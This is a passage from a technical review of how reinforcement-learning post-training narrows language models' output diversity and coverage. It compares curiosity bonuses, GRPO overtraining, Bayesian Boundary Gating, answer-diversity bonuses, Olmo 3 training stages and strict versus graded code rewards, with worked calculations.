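On summaries, curiosity reversed 8% to 50% of the rise in Self-BLEU, depending on the model, but only 6% to 18% of the rise in embedding similarity. The variety it recovered was therefore mostly in wording. It did better on instructions, where two models ended with a slightly lower Self-BLEU than their supervised versions, but it still reversed less than half of the rise in embedding similarity for every model.

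The loss in quality looks small. The reward score never fell by more than 0.03, but training optimized this same score, so it could miss flaws that the reward model does not detect. On MT-Bench, a separate set of questions graded by GPT-4, all four curiosity models scored 0.10 to 0.47 points higher than their plain RLHF counterparts on a ten-point scale.

Some of the recovered diversity evidently consists of errors. Sun and colleagues print five curiosity summaries of a post in which a 23-year-old with a linguistics degree asks about paying for graduate school. One summary describes the writer as female, which the post doesn't say, and garbles "grad schools". Another gives the writer an interest in pharmacy and paediatric psychology instead of speech pathology. Such mistakes lower Self-BLEU just as useful new details would. One example isn't enough to show how common they are.

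GPT-4 also compared the diversity of sets of ten summaries. It judged the curiosity model's set more diverse than plain RLHF's in 58%, 46%, 58% and 56% of cases for the four models. Each percentage comes from only 50 posts, too few to distinguish these results from chance. The average on instructions was 62%, which is more convincing.

### How the narrowing develops during training

In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) tracked the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model through six passes over the training prompts. Training used GRPO with a β of 0.05 and rewards from ArmoRM, an existing reward model. On 500 UltraFeedback prompts, the entropy of the first token fell with every pass, and sampled responses became more alike in meaning and style. A second algorithm, RLOO, gave similar results, so the effect isn't specific to GRPO.

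The first token depends only on the prompt, so it is easy to compare between epochs, but it is a narrow measure because a model that always opens with "Sure" can still continue in many ways. The comparison of whole responses is stronger evidence here.

Tomihari also compared the best reward among N samples before and after training. The trained model's advantage shrank as N grew, which suggests that part of the gain came from making good responses that the supervised model already produced occasionally more likely. Suppose the supervised model's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the trained model's follow one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. With one sample, the trained model's expected reward is 1 point higher. With sixteen, the expected best reward is about 1.77 for the supervised model and 1.88 for the trained model, a difference of only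 0.11.

To find out which samples cause the loss of entropy, Tomihari split the training data by reward. After one epoch, first-token entropy averaged 1.52 on the high-reward data and 2.44 on the low-reward data. He concludes that growing confidence on high-reward samples causes most of the fall. But the comparison doesn't include the two groups' entropies before training, so the gap may have existed from the start if prompts that attract high rewards tend to be those whose responses have an obvious opening.

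The paper's theoretical explanation concerns the network's last layer. Before choosing a token, the network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called a feature vector, and the last layer turns this vector into a score for each token. When a token receives a positive reward in one context, the update to the last layer also raises its score in other contexts with similar vectors. In Pythia, vectors for different prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.61. If the vectors have equal length, an update that raises a token's score for one prompt would therefore raise it about 61% as much for another prompt, on average.

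This could make a model reuse favoured words everywhere, but the argument assumes a positive reward. In GRPO, a group's advantages add up to zero, so if all eight responses to a prompt begin with the same word, the updates to that word's probability cancel out, regardless of the feature vectors. Similar features can spread an existing preference from one prompt to another, but they don't explain how the preference arises.

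### How a slight preference becomes a near-certainty

Rewards learned from preferences can turn a slight preference among raters into an almost fixed choice by the model. Developers usually train the reward model so that the difference between two responses' scores equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a funny wedding toast and 40% prefer a sentimental one. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the funny toast scores higher by log 1.5, or about 0.41.

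If the supervised model writes both toasts equally often, the best policy at β = 0.05 writes the funny one about 3,300 times as often as the other (1.5²⁰). At β = 1, it would write the funny one 60% of the time, matching the raters' preferences. These figures depend on the scale of the scores, which some developers change before training. But collecting more comparisons wouldn't solve the problem, because even a perfectly accurate reward model would reproduce the 60 to 40 split, and the policy trained at β = 0.05 would still amplify it.

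Raters disagree often enough for this to matter. Kirk and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 70% between people who compared the Reddit summaries. Some of the disagreements will come from careless ratings, but others will reflect real differences in taste. A reward based on checking the final answer doesn't depend on raters' taste.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

The toast example doesn't favour common responses over rare ones. If most raters had preferred an unusual toast, training would have made it the standard one. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that real ratings do favour common responses, because people systematically prefer text that feels familiar. They call this typicality bias and consider it a fundamental cause of mode collapse, whereas other work attributes the collapse to the training algorithm.

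Such a bias would compound the effect of the base model's own preferences. Suppose the reward for a response is its quality plus α × log base(y), where base(y) is its probability under the starting model. The best policy is then proportional to

base(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β)

For responses of equal quality, this bias has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + α/β). With α and β both at 0.05, that temperature is 0.5. Halving β lowers it to 0.33, and starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.89, 0.11 and 0.004. Without the bias, these probabilities would not change. Even a small preference for familiar text could therefore make a policy's outputs considerably less diverse when the KL penalty is weak.

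Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in existing preference datasets. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), they found that raters tended to choose the response to which a base model gave higher probability, even when both responses were equally correct. This supports the idea that familiarity affects ratings. But a base model also gives higher probability to text that is grammatical and clearly organised, and two equally correct responses can differ in both respects, so raters who simply value good writing would produce some of the same correlation.

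Typicality bias also can't explain all the observed narrowing. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use ratings, yet it can cause large losses of diversity, as it did in the version of Olmo 3 trained on solutions by two teacher models. The softmax dynamics described earlier can narrow a policy under a binary reward that involves no rater. At most, the bias is one cause among several, and its share would depend on α and β.

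Fine-tuned models' outputs are sometimes more varied than people's. Skobelev and colleagues compared how similar two samples from a model are with how similar two human responses are. On opinion surveys, samples from three of four instruction-tuned models were 1.6 to 2.9 times as similar as human responses. On programming problems, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than people. These ratios don't isolate the effect of a preference reward, because they compare models with people rather than with the same models before preference training.

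Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires no further training. *Verbalized sampling* asks the model to write several responses and state a probability for each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request to list all the answers, scoring how much of the range of possible answers each list covered (a different measure from pass@k). With up to 100 answers, the plain request scored 92.4% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% on GPT-4o, while the original verbalized-sampling prompt scored 89.3% and 77.6%. Much of this gap seems to come from where the instruction was placed, because the plain request scored only 83.0% and 76.3% when it was given as a system prompt, which sets standing instructions for the model. The comparison casts doubt on the advantage of stating probabilities, but raters could still favour familiar text even if this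 remedy were no better than asking for a list.

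## Do verifiable rewards push coverage below the base model?

Training on a verifiable reward makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt. But when the trained model and its base model each get hundreds of attempts, the base model often solves more problems. The result depends on the training run, though. In two papers, training the same base model with versions of GRPO led to opposite results.

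### The claim

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems its base model could already solve. They used coverage at large k to estimate which problems a model can solve at all. The paper was a best paper runner-up at NeurIPS, and many later papers respond to it.

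They compared models before and after RLVR on three kinds of task:

| Task | Models before RLVR | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Pretrained Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

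The base model was the pretrained one for mathematics, but for programming and images it had already gone through some fine-tuning. Most of the trained models were open releases from other groups, so the comparison covers several training recipes.

On every benchmark, the trained model did better at k = 1, but the base model overtook it as k grew. In mathematics, this usually happened at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Two other trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30% ahead of their base models on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, but eventually fell behind too. Yue and colleagues also found that pass@1 rose during training while pass@256 fell.

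They concluded that current RLVR makes correct solutions easier to sample but adds no fundamentally new ways of reasoning. As further evidence, they measured the perplexity of the trained models' solutions under the base model, which is low when the base model gives each token a high probability. They found that the base model could already produce these solutions. By contrast, they found that training on a stronger model's solutions can extend what the student model can solve.

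The crossing curves show that training lowered the chance of success on some problems, but the trained model may still have learned to solve others. Whether the base model already has a solution is also a matter of degree. A solution with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear in only about 1% of sets of 1,024 samples. If training raised its probability to 30%, most users would call that a new ability. Yue and colleagues count a problem as within the base model's ability if the model solves it within a practical number of samples.

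The sampling settings may have contributed to the loss. Yue and colleagues sampled both models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach 95%. Suppose two solution methods branch at one token, and training has moved their probabilities from 80% and 20% to 90% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.6, the rarer method's share becomes about 9% before training and 2.5% after it. Top-p then removes it from the trained model's samples, but not from the base model's. The trained model will never sample that method at this token, however many attempts it makes, even though the method's probability is still 10% before the sampling settings are applied. Yue and colleagues tested other temperatures too, but their main curves use these settings.

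### Wrong reasoning and longer training

Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that coverage counts correct answers even when the reasoning is wrong. This could favour the base model at large k, so they used CoT-Pass@k, which also checks the reasoning.

Yue and colleagues had partly addressed this problem by reading solutions. On GSM8K, they looked at problems that a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Of the base model's 25 such problems, 24 had at least one response with correct reasoning, as did 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, they found correct reasoning for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six.

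This check shows that the base model can solve most of these problems with correct reasoning, but not how many attempts it needs. Suppose 1% of its responses give the right answer, but only a quarter of those follow from correct reasoning. With 128 attempts, ordinary coverage is 0.72, while coverage that counts only correctly reasoned answers is 0.27. With 1,024 attempts, the stricter measure reaches 0.92. Requiring correct reasoning could therefore move the crossing point of the curves to a much larger k, or beyond the number of samples tested.

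A program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck, so wrong reasoning is a less convincing explanation in programming. Yue and colleagues report that the base models overtook the trained ones there too. Wrong reasoning may change the size of the effect in mathematics, but it probably can't explain the whole result.

Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, challenged the claim by training for longer and found that this extended coverage on some tasks, which suggests that the base model's coverage isn't a fixed upper limit. Yue and colleagues' conclusion was about the RLVR methods of the time, however, and they suggested scaling up reinforcement learning as a way past the limit. Longer training doesn't reliably extend coverage. In the overtraining experiments described below, coverage fell when training continued on the same problems.

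### Opposite results from one base model

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with a variant of GRPO at up to 1,024 samples. The variant omits the KL penalty and lets the probability of a token rise further in one update before clipping takes effect. Coverage on two years of AIME, in per cent, was:

| Samples | AIME 2024, base | AIME 2024, GRPO variant | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, GRPO variant |
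|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 63.3 | 70.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| 256 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| 512 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| 1,024 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 |

With 1,024 samples per problem, the trained model solves 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, compared with 24 for the base model, and 21 of the 30 on AIME 2025, compared with 20. A problem with a success probability of 0.001 has a 64% chance of at least one correct response in 1,024 attempts, so a one-problem gap could easily reverse in a repeat of the test. Even at 32 samples, the trained model's results on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across three repeats. These results neither confirm nor refute the claim that RLVR lowers coverage.

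MATH-500 allows a better comparison because it has 500 problems. With 32 samples per problem, the GRPO variant raised coverage from 92.1% to 94.4%, or by about 12 problems. But when Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained the same base model with ordinary GRPO, coverage at the same sample count fell from 92.6% to 89.7%, or by about 15 problems. The two base model scores differ by only 0.5 points, so most of the difference between the results comes from the trained models.

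One possible reason is how often training repeated the same problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems for about twenty passes. The other run took 350 steps of 128 problems each, about one pass through a dataset of roughly 46,000. The two runs also differed in their training problems, clipping rules and maximum response length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of repetition.

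The comparison also depends on how answers are scored. Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept a response if any of its boxed answers is correct, even if it isn't the last one. This rule raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. They conclude that part of the early gain from RLVR comes from presenting answers in the expected form. Stricter scoring would lower the base model's scores, especially at small k, and could shift the crossing point even if mathematical ability stayed the same.

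### Training on problems that are already solved

Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute the loss of coverage to *overtraining*, meaning continued updates on problems where coverage can hardly improve further. They sampled eight responses per problem during training. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success probability is 1/8, which is already enough for almost perfect coverage with 256 attempts.

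By this estimate, pass@256 can improve noticeably only on problems where none of the eight responses is correct. In GRPO, the reward produces no update from a group of responses that are all incorrect. The training signal therefore comes from problems where pass@1 can still rise but pass@256 is already close to its maximum.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues measured performance on training and test problems over 20 passes through the training problems. The share of training problems with at least seven correct responses out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at around 72%. On two harder test sets, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

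The formula applies to each training problem separately, so it doesn't rule out that updates on solved problems improve coverage on the test sets, which contain other problems. Training on a problem the model solves half the time might teach it a method it needs for a harder one. To test this, Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained separate models, each updated only on problems with a specific number of correct responses (zero, one, four or eight).

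Training only on problems with zero correct responses raised pass@256 above the base model on both test sets. Training on problems with more correct responses could lower it, and the drop tended to grow with the number of correct responses. The test used an algorithm that, unlike GRPO, still updates the model when all responses in a group are wrong. It makes those responses less likely, which leaves more probability for others. The result supports the paper's account, although each setting had only one run.

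### Problems gained and lost

Chen, Zheng and colleagues also counted the problems that the model started and stopped solving during training. They sampled 256 responses to each of 976 problems from three test sets, both before and after training. The base model solved 711 of the problems at least once and never solved the other 265. After 20 passes, the trained model solved 38 of those 265 at least once, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711.

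The losses are better established than the gains. If training had left every success probability unchanged, chance would have produced about as many gains as losses, so 152 losses against 38 gains indicates a real decline. Of the lost problems, 32 had at least five correct responses before training. If a problem's success probability was unchanged and the two tests together produced five correct responses, the chance that all five came from the test before training is about 3%.

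By contrast, 21 of the 38 gains are based on a single correct response out of 256, and only three on five or more. A base model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of giving no correct response in 256 attempts, so the problem can look unsolvable before training and solvable afterwards even if its success rate hasn't changed. Chen, Zheng and colleagues point out that 68 of the 265 problems were solvable at two or more consecutive checkpoints. A single lucky response is a less likely explanation for these, but a problem with a constant success rate of 0.3% could also produce this pattern.

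Their proposed remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), gives more weight to problems the model solves less often. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem gets all eight responses wrong 66% of the time, so BBG can't assume that a problem with no correct responses is unsolvable. It starts by treating all success probabilities as equally likely and updates this belief from the eight responses. It then computes how much a small increase in the success probability would raise coverage on average. With k set to 16, problems with zero, one, two and three correct responses get weights of 6.00, 2.09, 0.66 and 0.19. Problems with four or more produce no update to the model.

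Chen, Zheng and colleagues added BBG to W-RF, an algorithm that gives correct responses less weight than wrong ones. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@256, in per cent:

| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 20 passes | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
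| W-RF, 5 passes | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG kept pass@256 at or above the base model's level on all four test sets, while ordinary GRPO lowered it from 96.2% to 93.0% on MATH-500 and from 53.3% to 46.7% on AIME 2025. On the three larger sets, BBG's pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's, so it preserved coverage but did not extend it. Its ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems. BBG's pass@1 on the larger sets was 0.9 to 1.8 points lower than with 20 passes of W-RF.

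Stopping W-RF after five passes recovered much of the lost coverage without any new method, but it lost more pass@1 than BBG did. The figures come from one run per method, all on the same 7-billion-parameter model and training set.

### How narrowing spreads to unsolved problems

Overtraining explains why many updates don't help coverage, but not why they would reduce it on other problems. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) offer an explanation in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*: when training makes answers to solved problems less varied, answers to unsolved problems become less varied too.

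One study compared whole GRPO runs with repeated sampling from the unchanged base model, using the same number of samples for both. For example, a run that samples 16 responses per problem in each pass has drawn 160 per problem after ten passes, so the study compared it with 160 responses per problem from the base model. It tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the pretrained Qwen-2.5-7B, each on two sets of mathematics problems. The GRPO runs solved problems faster at first, but repeated sampling from the base model eventually solved more of the training problems.

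If training on one problem didn't affect the others, the run would solve as many problems as repeated sampling from the base model does. Until the model first solves a problem, all its responses to that problem are wrong and the reward produces no update from them, so its chance of success would stay at the base model's level. A shortfall means that updates from other problems have lowered that chance. Tomihari's finding that a network represents different prompts in similar ways suggests how an update from one problem could affect another.

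Song and colleagues measured variety by counting the different final answers to each problem, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same. The GRPO runs produced fewer different answers than the base model, both overall and on problems they had not yet solved. The comparison on unsolved problems is weaker because the two models leave different problems unsolved. Some problems that only the base model solves are in the GRPO run's unsolved set, and these may attract fewer different answers anyway. The smaller number of problems solved by the GRPO runs is more direct evidence because it doesn't depend on this comparison.

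Losing variety on an unsolved problem can greatly reduce coverage. Suppose the base model spreads its responses over 40 answers and gives the correct one 0.5% of the time. If training on other problems concentrates the responses on a few common wrong answers, the correct one might drop to 0.05%. Coverage with 256 attempts would then fall from 0.72 to 0.12, while pass@1 would fall by less than half a percentage point. Narrowing could also help, but only if the correct answer were among the few that remained common.

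### A bonus for less common answers

Rewarding variety directly is hard because a model can write the same solution in very many ways. But even across many samples, the base models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average. Song and colleagues therefore count final answers instead of whole responses.

Their first bonus shrinks as the model repeats an answer to the same problem during the run. If the model has given that answer N times, the bonus is 1/√N, up to a maximum of 1. The first use of an answer earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The trainer multiplies the bonus by a small weight and adds it to the response's advantage, but only on the reasoning tokens, so the model can't earn it just by changing the number at the end.

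This bonus helped the model solve more training problems but didn't consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it encouraged the model to return to answers already marked wrong. They got better results by subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus for its first three uses, nothing for the fourth and a penalty after that. The bonus doesn't apply if every response in a group is correct.

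A model could still get this bonus by giving the same rare answer eight times in one group. The second method, called Batch, therefore penalises repetition within the group. The penalty for each response is the number of other responses with the same answer, divided by the size of the group. If five of eight responses give one answer, two give another and one gives a third, the penalties are 0.5, 0.125 and 0. With the weight of 0.1 used for Llama, the largest penalty lowers the advantage by only 0.05. If the five matching answers are correct, their advantage before the penalty is about 0.77, so training still reinforces them.

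On Qwen, Batch raised the number of different answers in a group of eight from 4.81 to 5.39 on problems the model had not yet solved, but the number stayed at 2.28 on solved problems. The extra answers can still be wrong.

Song and colleagues repeated each training run with three random seeds and tested the models on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and two years of AIME. The table gives average pass@32 at the best checkpoint and at the end of training:

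| Model and training problems | GRPO, best | GRPO, final | Batch, best | Batch, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 0.465 | 0.395 | 0.467 | 0.426 |
| Llama, DAPO | 0.474 | 0.362 | 0.469 | 0.410 |
| Qwen, MATH | 0.634 | 0.593 | 0.629 | 0.610 |
| Qwen, DAPO | 0.627 | 0.580 | 0.631 | 0.594 |

At the end of training, Batch had higher pass@32 than ordinary GRPO in all four settings, and its pass@1 was at least as high. It avoided 30% to 44% of the drop from GRPO's best checkpoint to its final one. At the best checkpoints, however, the two methods had almost the same pass@32, so the bonus mainly slowed the decline late in training.

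In every setting, stopping ordinary GRPO at its best checkpoint would have given higher pass@32 than training with Batch to the end. Song and colleagues used test results to identify the best checkpoints, so a developer would need a separate set of problems to decide when to stop.

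## Which kinds of reward narrow outputs more?

Preference rewards made a model's summaries nearly identical in some experiments, and verifiable rewards lowered coverage in others. These experiments also used different models, tasks and measures, so they don't show which kind of reward narrows outputs more. Comparisons that hold more of these factors fixed don't give a simple answer either. The model's state before reinforcement learning can matter as much as the reward, and one published ranking of rewards is based largely on a single benchmark.

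### What a fair comparison has to match

Two runs that test different rewards should start from the same model and use the same prompts. Keeping the prompts the same is hard because different rewards usually need different training data. For example, a reward for passing tests needs programming problems, and a reward for correct sums needs mathematics problems. Programming problems are an exception when the same tests can produce either a strict reward or a graded one.

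The runs should also be compared after a similar amount of learning, rather than a similar number of steps. Suppose one reward raises accuracy from 50% to 80% and preserves 70% of the model's original diversity, while another raises accuracy only to 52% and preserves 95%. The second reward may have preserved more diversity only because the model learned less. A better test would compare the runs when both reach 52% accuracy, or at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

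A third kind of run, in which a coin flip decides the reward, would help as a control. Under GRPO, each response's advantage would average zero, so nothing would push the policy in a particular direction on average. The policy would still drift because each group's coin flips would favour some responses by chance, and a rare solution could disappear this way. Any narrowing in such a run would come from the training procedure, not from what the reward measures.

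Evaluations also have to match in temperature, number of samples and the treatment of reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning in their study of Olmo 3 by making models that normally reason before answering skip that step. On Reddit posts, the average embedding distance between summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the pretrained model's 0.353, and it also rose on two sets of news articles. This contradicts their conclusion that skipping the reasoning didn't restore diversity on any task, although diversity hardly changed on most tasks other than summarization. The summaries also got much worse. An AI judge preferred them to the reference summaries in 12.5% of cases, down from 38.2%, so some of the recovered variety probably consists of mistakes.

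### What each stage of Olmo 3's training removed

The Olmo 3 study is unusually useful for comparing rewards because the model's developers released a version from every stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics and code. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt, using about 500 prompts for most tasks, and removed any reasoning traces before measuring diversity.

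The versions belong to three lines that share one pretrained model. The Think line was trained on worked solutions from two teacher models, then on preferences, then with verifiable rewards. The Instruct line started from the Think model after its supervised stage, then went through supervised fine-tuning on more varied sources, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero line was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model.

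The preference stage in these lines uses direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO takes pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, and trains the policy on them without a separate reward model. The table gives the average embedding distance between responses to the same prompt, as a share of the pretrained model's:

| Line | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
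|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six runs) | – | – | 93% |

In the Instruct line, the preference stage removed 37% of the remaining diversity, and the verifiable stage then removed 13% of what was left. This fits the prediction that preferences narrow outputs more than verifiable rewards do, but the order of the stages could also explain it, because the model had less diversity to lose by the verifiable stage. The effect of the preference stage also differed between the two lines. It removed 23 points in one and 4 in the other, although both used largely the same pool of prompts.

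Similar rewards had opposite effects most clearly in the verifiable-reward stage, which raised average diversity in the Think line and lowered it in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model had already reached a floor in diversity, which left it room to explore, while the Instruct model still had diversity that training could reduce. Whatever the reason, verifiable rewards don't remove a fixed amount of diversity.

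On some tasks, training with verifiable rewards removed much of the diversity. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the Instruct model's embedding distance was 0.105 after supervised fine-tuning, rose to 0.141 after DPO and fell to 0.078 after the verifiable rewards. DPO had therefore added part of the diversity that the verifiable rewards removed. Having fewer wrong answers explains little of the drop, because accuracy rose only from 77% to 80% in the last stage and the distance among correct answers also fell by almost half.

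From the pretrained model to the final Think model, EAD, a length-corrected measure of varied wording, rose on ten of the fifteen tasks, while embedding distance, which measures varied meaning, fell on all of them. The gap was widest for stories, where EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 and embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as varied phrasing of the same content. EAD may also have risen because training removed repetition within responses, which is common in pretrained models. Such repetition lowers EAD, so removing it would raise the score even if the stories became no more different from one another.

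The verifiable stage reversed this pattern in the Think line. It lowered EAD on nearly every task, while embedding distance rose on most. Whether this stage appears to have narrowed the model therefore depends on whether diversity is measured by wording or by meaning.

### Four rewards on one pretrained model

The RL-Zero runs come closest to a direct comparison of rewards. Four of them start from the same pretrained model and use about 105,000 prompts each, but each has a different reward: one for mathematics, one for code, one for following instructions and one for a general set of tasks. Two more runs, from the later Olmo 3.1 release, trained for longer, one on mathematics and the other on code.

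Karouzos and colleagues report that the instruction-following run kept 99% of the pretrained model's diversity and the code run kept 88%, with mathematics in between. They conclude that more specific rewards reduce diversity more. On this account, fewer responses can earn a reward for passing tests than a reward for following a format.

The general reward doesn't fit this order. Averaged over the same fifteen tasks, its run kept 87% of its diversity, slightly less than the code run, though a general reward should be the least specific of the four. Karouzos and colleagues compare these two runs only on the three programming tasks, where the general run kept 100% and the code run 90%. But the code run's diversity rose on HumanEval, which asks for short functions. Most of its loss came from CRUXEval, which asks for the output of a given program, so the loss is weak evidence of how varied the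 model's own programs are.

CRUXEval also accounts for much of the instruction-following run's high average. The run's embedding distance on that benchmark doubled, from 0.239 to 0.491. Without CRUXEval, the mathematics run kept the most diversity, at 95%, followed by the instruction-following run at 93%, the code run at 89% and the general run at 87%.

The longer runs are a further difficulty. The next table shows what each run kept on the eight tasks outside mathematics, question answering and code, and its average Vendi score, the effective number of different responses, over all fifteen:

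| Reward | Embedding distance, eight tasks | Vendi score, fifteen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94% | 96% |
| Mathematics, longer training | 94% | 96% |
| Instruction following | 92% | 98% |
| Code | 85% | 92% |
| Code, longer training | 94% | 95% |
| General | 83% | 90% |

The longer code run kept more diversity than the shorter one by both measures, although more training should have narrowed the model further if the narrowness of the code reward caused the loss. The two code runs may differ in more than length, and each reward has only one run of each kind. But the difference between the two code runs is about as large as the difference between code and mathematics, so the ranking could easily change with another set of runs.

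About half of the gap between the two code runs comes from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. On Alpaca, the shorter code run's embedding distance was 44% below the pretrained model's, but its Vendi score fell only from 2.2 to 2.1, and its measures of wording and logical disagreement both rose. Embedding distance may have fallen so much because the pretrained model gave a few responses far from all the others and training removed them. A few outliers can raise the average distance considerably without adding many different answers.

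It's also unclear how much the models learned. The code run raised single-sample accuracy on HumanEval from 1.6% to 2.7%, and on MBPP from 23.9% to 24.8%, so learning to program can hardly explain its loss of diversity. The longer code run reached 66.5% on HumanEval but only 25.4% on MBPP. This uneven gain suggests that the model mostly learned to write its programs in the form HumanEval's tests require.

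The instruction-following run made the clearest progress on its own task. The share of its IFEval responses that satisfied all the constraints rose from 44.7% to 59.7%, while its diversity on IFEval rose from 0.349 to 0.397. The verifiable reward thus improved the skill it targeted without narrowing the responses to that task. This result may depend on the task, because an enormous number of texts can satisfy a prompt that asks for exactly three paragraphs, and a model can learn to count paragraphs without changing what it writes in them.

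The general run lost the most diversity on Alpaca, the task where it improved most. Its embedding distance there was less than half the pretrained model's. An AI judge preferred its responses to the pretrained model's in 76.7% of cases, compared with 53.1% for the mathematics run and 55.4% for the code run. The amount of learning could therefore explain part of its low diversity. But the instruction-following run lost almost as much distance on Alpaca, and its responses were preferred in only 32.8% of cases, so the amount of learning can't be the whole explanation.

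### Passing every test or a share of them

Bagirov and colleagues compared a strict and a graded reward on the same programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, with GRPO on 2,490 of the easier problems from CodeContests. One run gave a program 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, and the other gave it the share of tests passed. They tested both on 276 further CodeContests problems and on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems. All figures count only programs that pass every test:

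| Reward | CodeContests, pass@1 | CodeContests, pass@128 | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.1% | 54.1% | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| Share of tests passed | 25.7% | 51.6% | 26.8% | 49.3% |
| All tests or nothing | 9.2% | 22.7% | 11.7% | 23.0% |

The graded reward produced the usual tradeoff of higher accuracy on one attempt and slightly lower coverage over many attempts. On CodeContests, coverage fell by about seven problems. The strict reward made the model worse overall, cutting both coverage and accuracy by more than half, so the comparison doesn't show that a strict reward narrows outputs more than a graded one.

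A lack of signal explains part of the failure. The group size was eight, and before training the model's pass@8 on the test problems was 37.4%. On the other 62.6% of problems, none of the eight programs was fully correct, and the strict reward produces no update from such a group. Bagirov and colleagues split the problems into training and test sets at random, so the share of groups without a correct program should have been similar during training.

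Under the graded reward, many groups in which no program passed every test still provided a training signal. The best of eight programs was expected to pass 54.4% of its tests. Since 37.4% of groups contain a program that passes every test, the best program in the remaining groups must pass about 27% on average. The graded reward can therefore reinforce a program that handles a few simple cases long before the model can solve the whole problem.

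Missing signal alone would have left the model at its starting 21.1%, but it fell to 9.2%, so something in the updates did harm. When one program in eight passes, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so rare lucky successes strongly influence the updates. Combined with a learning rate chosen for other runs, this could have made training unstable, though the published results are not enough to confirm this.

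The strict run had not collapsed to one program per problem, because 128 attempts solved about 2.5 times as many problems as one attempt did. That ratio was nearly the same before training, so the result is better described as a failure to learn than as narrowing. This is not the usual outcome of a 0-or-1 reward, which raised single-sample accuracy in the mathematical runs in other papers.

Longer training with the graded reward showed no sign of a steady decline. Bagirov and colleagues trained for four passes instead of one and measured the expected best share of tests passed among 128 programs. On CodeContests, it was 71.0% before training, 68.8% after one pass and 69.6% after four. On LiveCodeBench, it was 59.8%, 58.6% and 60.9% at the same points. These changes are small, and partly correct programs can raise this score but not coverage.

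### When the best responses tie

A graded reward should narrow a model's outputs more than a binary one only where the best responses get different scores. Fully correct programs all get the same score. In optimisation problems such as delivery routing, scores usually differ, because shorter routes get a higher reward and two routes rarely have exactly the same length.

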